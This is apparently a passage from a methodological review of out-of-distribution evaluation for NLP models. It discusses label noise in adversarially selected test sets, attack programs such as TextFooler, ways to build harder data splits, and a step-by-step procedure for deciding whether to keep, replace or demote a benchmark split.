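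GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned on Amazon or MNLI, so the differences between its scores are not ordinary gaps. They mostly reflect how hard each test is for it and anything it learned about the datasets in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the developer could tell which datasets were new to it.

### Wrong labels and unfair comparisons

BOSS selects whole datasets. Selecting single examples because a model got them wrong causes a more serious problem, because a model also appears to be wrong when the label is. Let ε be the proportion of candidates with a wrong label and a the model's accuracy against the true answers. If there are two labels, the model is equally accurate on both kinds of candidate and nobody checks the labels, the proportion of wrong labels among the selected examples is

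εa / [εa + (1 − ε)(1 − a)].

Suppose 3% of the candidate examples have wrong labels. If a study builds its test from the examples an 80% accurate model appears to get wrong, 11% of the test's labels will be wrong. That share rises to 22% with a 90% accurate model and 50% with a 97% accurate model, because more of a better model's apparent errors are labeling errors.

Programs that edit text to fool a model also produce wrong labels. They change words or letters until the model's prediction changes, and studies usually assume that the correct label stays the same. Gupta and colleagues checked this assumption for five such programs by asking GPT-4 to label edited MNLI pairs. For three of the programs, the edit changed the correct label about 40% of the time on average, and for a fourth, BAE, even more often. On news articles, the figure ranged from 11% to 32%. GPT-4 itself mislabeled an estimated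 10% to 20% of examples, so these rates are rough, but they are still too high to ignore.

They then counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model, left the correct label unchanged and escaped a detector of edited text. On MNLI, the success rate of the attack program TextFooler against the largest GPT-2 model fell from 94.9% to 6%. Much of that drop may be due to the detector, which was trained on TextFooler's edits, so the 6% figure doesn't apply to a model without such a detector.

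Choosing test examples by one model's errors can also make a comparison between models unfair. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 examples wrong and share 50 of those errors. On a test made from the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%, even though they are equally accurate on the full set. A test made from the second model's errors reverses the scores. The comparison should therefore exclude the model used for selection and any closely related models that are likely to make the same mistakes.

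Bell and colleagues require that a benchmark distinguish between methods, and a test can be too hard to do so. When Yuan and colleagues tested five training methods meant to improve robustness on ANLI, those methods and ordinary fine-tuning all scored between 34.5% and 36.5%, while guessing would give about 33%.

Adversarial construction may even change the proportions of the labels. Models that were more accurate on Civil Comments, where the task is to recognize toxic comments, tended to be less accurate on AdvCivil, which adds typos and distracting sentences to such comments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that better models relied more on shortcuts that these changes had removed. Their other results point to a simpler explanation:

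| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |
|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, instruction only | 10.60% | 80.92% |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples in the prompt | 89.70% | 20.17% |

If about 10% of the comments in Civil Comments and 80% of those in AdvCivil were toxic, T0-3B would get roughly these scores by calling every comment toxic, and LLaMA-7B would get roughly its scores by calling every comment harmless. Any model that became more inclined to answer "harmless" would then gain on Civil Comments and lose on AdvCivil, whatever words it relied on. Measuring accuracy separately for each label would show which explanation is right.

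### The case for adversarial tests

Yuan and colleagues want hard tests so that a benchmark remains useful as models improve. This is reasonable because if every model scores 95%, the remaining differences are small and partly due to wrong labels, so researchers learn little from running the test again.

People sometimes adapt their text to defeat a model. Someone whose abusive post is blocked by a filter may rewrite it until it gets through. For such a filter, examples written to fool a model are closer to the shift that matters than a random sample of comments from another website.

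There is also some evidence that adversarial questions reveal more than ordinary ones. Štefánik and colleagues found that AdversarialQA scores indicated models' reliance on known shortcuts much better than SearchQA scores did. Yet SearchQA has the largest drop of the BOSS question-answering tests, from an F1 of 93.14 on SQuAD to 37.47, so BOSS's third rule can favour a test that detects shortcuts poorly.

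The better adversarial sets reduce the problems of selection. AdversarialQA combines questions written to fool several different models, so it depends less on the faults of any one of them. For AdvCivil, three people removed examples whose label no longer fitted or whose text no longer made sense. A study that builds its own set should use several models, have people remove faulty examples, and measure how well people do on the final version. It should also report results on an ordinary OOD test, because people trying to defeat a model don't write questions in the same proportions as users would.

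### Three ways to build a new split

When no suitable dataset exists, researchers can split an existing one so that the test examples differ from the training examples in a chosen way.

One way to build an OOD test is to group texts whose hidden states, the internal vectors a model computes for each text, are similar, and then hold out whole groups. Chemists do the same with clusters of similar molecules. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) applies this method to hate speech, using four language models and two datasets that include posts from Reddit, Twitter and Gab. The models' performance on these splits was close to their worst case.

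No single surface property of the splits clearly predicted how hard they were, so hand-made splits by topic or length might miss such failures. It also makes a bad result hard to interpret. A developer learns that the model fails on some of the examples but not what those examples have in common, and so can't easily collect more of them.

Another way is to hold out the texts that a language model finds least likely. For a text of T words or word pieces w₁ to w_T, the score is the average log probability of each one given those before it:

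score = (1/T) × Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}).

Averaging keeps long texts from scoring low just because they are long. The split tests how well a model handles unusual wording. The score doesn't use the label or the model's answer, so it doesn't directly select mislabelled texts. It will, however, select misspelt and garbled texts, which researchers should remove unless users write that way.

Both methods depend on the model that supplies the vectors or probabilities. Whether the difficulty transfers to other models is something to measure:

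1. Build the split with one model.
2. Train a second model, from a different family, on this split and on a random split of the same size.
3. Compare its accuracy on the two.

If the second model's performance drops much less than the first's, the split mainly tests the first model. Splits based on rare wording may well transfer better than splits based on clusters of hidden states, since similar sentences should be unusual for two models trained on similar text.

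The third way is to increase the shift in steps. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) did this for small classifiers, called probes, that use a language model's internal states to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The researchers kept the test data and the amount of training data the same, and changed only where the training data came from.

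The score is the prediction-rejection ratio. It measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the least certain ones are discarded, and it is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. These are results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three question-answering datasets:

| Training data | SAPLMA, middle layer | HUQ-SATMD |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
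| Several datasets, without the test dataset | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.25 |

SAPLMA reads hidden states. HUQ-SATMD combines a probe with the probability the language model assigns to its own answer. That probability alone scored 0.57 and needs no training. A study that used only the second row would have concluded that HUQ-SATMD is robust, but in the third row it does worse than a random ordering.

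Because the test data never change, a drop in performance from the top row measures the effect of the training data, not a harder test. The same comparison defines the shift cost. Stacey and colleagues order the steps from least to most out of distribution, but the scale is imperfect, since SAPLMA did worse after training on one dataset for the same task than after training on several for a different task. The variety of the training data seems to matter as well as its distance from the test data.

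The size of the loss also depends on how a study judges the answers. In the last row of the table, which uses an automatic score, SAPLMA kept 51% of its in-distribution result. It kept 66% when a language model judged which answers were correct.

### Why one test isn't enough

Stacey and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of such probes. In 54% of the papers, researchers tested only one type of shift, and no two papers used the same combination of OOD datasets. 61% of the papers omitted a strong supervised baseline, and 46% omitted a strong unsupervised one. Omitting the unsupervised baseline matters because, on short answers, the language model's own probability beat every trained method in every OOD setting except one. Positive claims often came from synthetic data or from mild shifts like the one in the second row of the table.

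Boglioni and colleagues studied the same problem in natural language inference. The published version of their study covers OPT, OLMo2 and the 2025 model SmolLM-3B. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, then tested it on the other one and on six more datasets: SciTail (science exam questions), WNLI (what a pronoun refers to), RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS. Guessing gives 50% on each.

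After training on MNLI, SmolLM-3B scored 93.7% on MNLI and 94.8% on SNLI. It would pass the 90% and three-point rule, though the task was easier because it had two labels instead of three. But it scored only 63.4% on HANS and 52.6% on SciTail, which is hardly better than guessing. Boglioni and colleagues found that each model did badly on at least one test. They also say that at least one model generalized successfully on every test, which is generous for HANS, where the best score was 68.8%.

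They then asked whether improvement on one OOD test goes with improvement on another. A plain correlation would mostly reflect that a model gets better at everything as it learns, so they removed the effect of ID accuracy:

1. Save the model's accuracy on every test at several points t during fine-tuning.
2. For each OOD test d, fit a smooth curve f_d that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy to get the residual, e_d(t) = OOD_d(t) − f_d(ID(t)).
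4. Correlate the residuals of two tests.

The result is the partial correlation,

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e_{d₁}, e_{d₂}).

The residual is a kind of effective robustness, measured within a training run rather than across models. A positive ρ means that when the model does better on one test than its ID accuracy predicts, it tends to do so on the other too.

| Model | SNLI and HANS, trained on MNLI | MNLI and HANS, trained on SNLI | HANS and ANLI, trained on MNLI |
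|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | −0.35 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| OPT-30B | −0.45 | −0.51 | 0.38 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SmolLM-3B | 0.55 | −0.54 | 0.81 |

For models trained on MNLI, doing unexpectedly well on SNLI went with doing unexpectedly badly on HANS in all four sizes of OPT, but with doing well on HANS in OLMo2 and SmolLM. For SmolLM, the relation between HANS and the other large dataset changed sign depending on the training data. Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern by model family, size or training dataset, and concluded that the relation between two tests isn't a fixed property of the tests.

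That may be slightly too strong, because the partial correlation between HANS and ANLI was positive in 15 of 16 cases across all eight models and both training datasets, and the exception was only −0.02. Both are adversarial sets, so they may be hard for some of the same reasons. But the strength of the correlation varied from almost nothing to 0.84, too widely for one test to replace the other.

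The correlations are also noisy. A model changes little between neighbouring points in a run, so many measurements may amount to only a few independent observations, and scores on two unrelated tests can rise or fall together by chance. The fitted curves explained about 62% of the variation in OOD accuracy on average, but only 23% for one model on MNLI. The accuracies themselves are firmer evidence. SmolLM-3B scored 94.8% on SNLI but 52.6% on SciTail, which nobody could reasonably have predicted from the SNLI score.

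A study should use several tests that differ in kind. If it used three sets of film reviews, the second and third would add little to the first. It could instead use one test with a new genre, one with a weakened shortcut and one with material written after the model's training data ends.

### A procedure for one model and one split

The steps below put the cheaper checks before most of the expensive ones, so a study can often stop early.

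1. Name the shift. Write down what changes between the two datasets, what should stay the same and how large a loss would matter. Check that both tests use the same labels in similar proportions. This takes a few hours of reading and no computing.

2. Check the model's exposure to the test. Compare dates, and search the pretraining data for test items and similar material where the data are public. The cost runs from minutes for a date to thousands of processor hours for retraining a model without the material. If nobody can establish exposure, record it as unknown and continue.

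3. Estimate the gap with its interval. Fine-tune the model at least five times and use an equivalence test against the margin from step 1. For a three-point margin and accuracies near 90%, each test needs at least 1,240 labelled examples. Computing costs depend on size. Gupta and colleagues note that fully fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on a dataset as large as MNLI requires splitting the model across several GPUs, even with the largest available to them.

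4. Estimate the shift cost. Train the same model on data like the test and compare the two versions on the OOD test. *Measuring the Robustness of Natural Language Processing Models to Domain Shifts* calls the ordinary gap the Source Drop and describes its counterpart, the Target Drop, as overlooked. This step roughly doubles the computing and needs a labelled training set from the target, which is often the most expensive item in the whole procedure.

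5. Inspect subsets. Report accuracy by label and by any known group, and have people recheck a random sample of the model's errors, which takes about a day for 200 short texts. Then test the suspected shortcut directly. According to Gupta and colleagues, an expert can write a contrast set of about 1,000 examples in a week.

6. Compare models. Run at least one weaker model and one from another family to see whether the result belongs to the split or to the model. Published predictions make this almost free. Without them it can be the largest computing cost: the experiments by Boglioni and colleagues took 5,500 GPU hours.

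7. Keep the split, replace it or demote it to a regression test, which is a test that developers rerun on each new version to catch the loss of an ability the model already had. Keeping or demoting it costs one run of the test per version. Replacing it means returning to step 1 with a new dataset.

The results lead to different decisions:

| Result | Decision for this model |
|---|---|
| The interval for the gap or the shift cost includes the margin | Add examples or training runs before deciding |
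| The shift cost is clearly above the margin | Keep the split, even if the gap is small |
| The gap is large but the shift cost is small | Replace it as a test of shift; keep it if users will send such inputs |
| The gap and the shift cost are small, but one subset fails | Keep the subset as a separate test and demote the rest |
| The gap and the shift cost are small and no subset fails | Demote it to a regression test |
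| Accuracy is near guessing, or many errors are wrong labels | Correct the labels or replace the split |

If T5-11B did not fail on any subset of SNLI, the split from MNLI to SNLI would become a regression test for that model, and DNLI would replace it as the main test of a new genre. The upper bounds on the model's gap and shift cost were both below three points, although neither allows for variation between training runs. RoBERTa-base still showed a gap, so a researcher would keep the split for that model at least until someone had measured the shift cost.

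Demoting a split is safer than deleting it because later models can fail where earlier ones succeeded, as the distilled Qwen2.5 student did on the shift from SST-2 to Yelp. Rerunning the old test would reveal such a failure and would only require labelling a few thousand reviews by machine.
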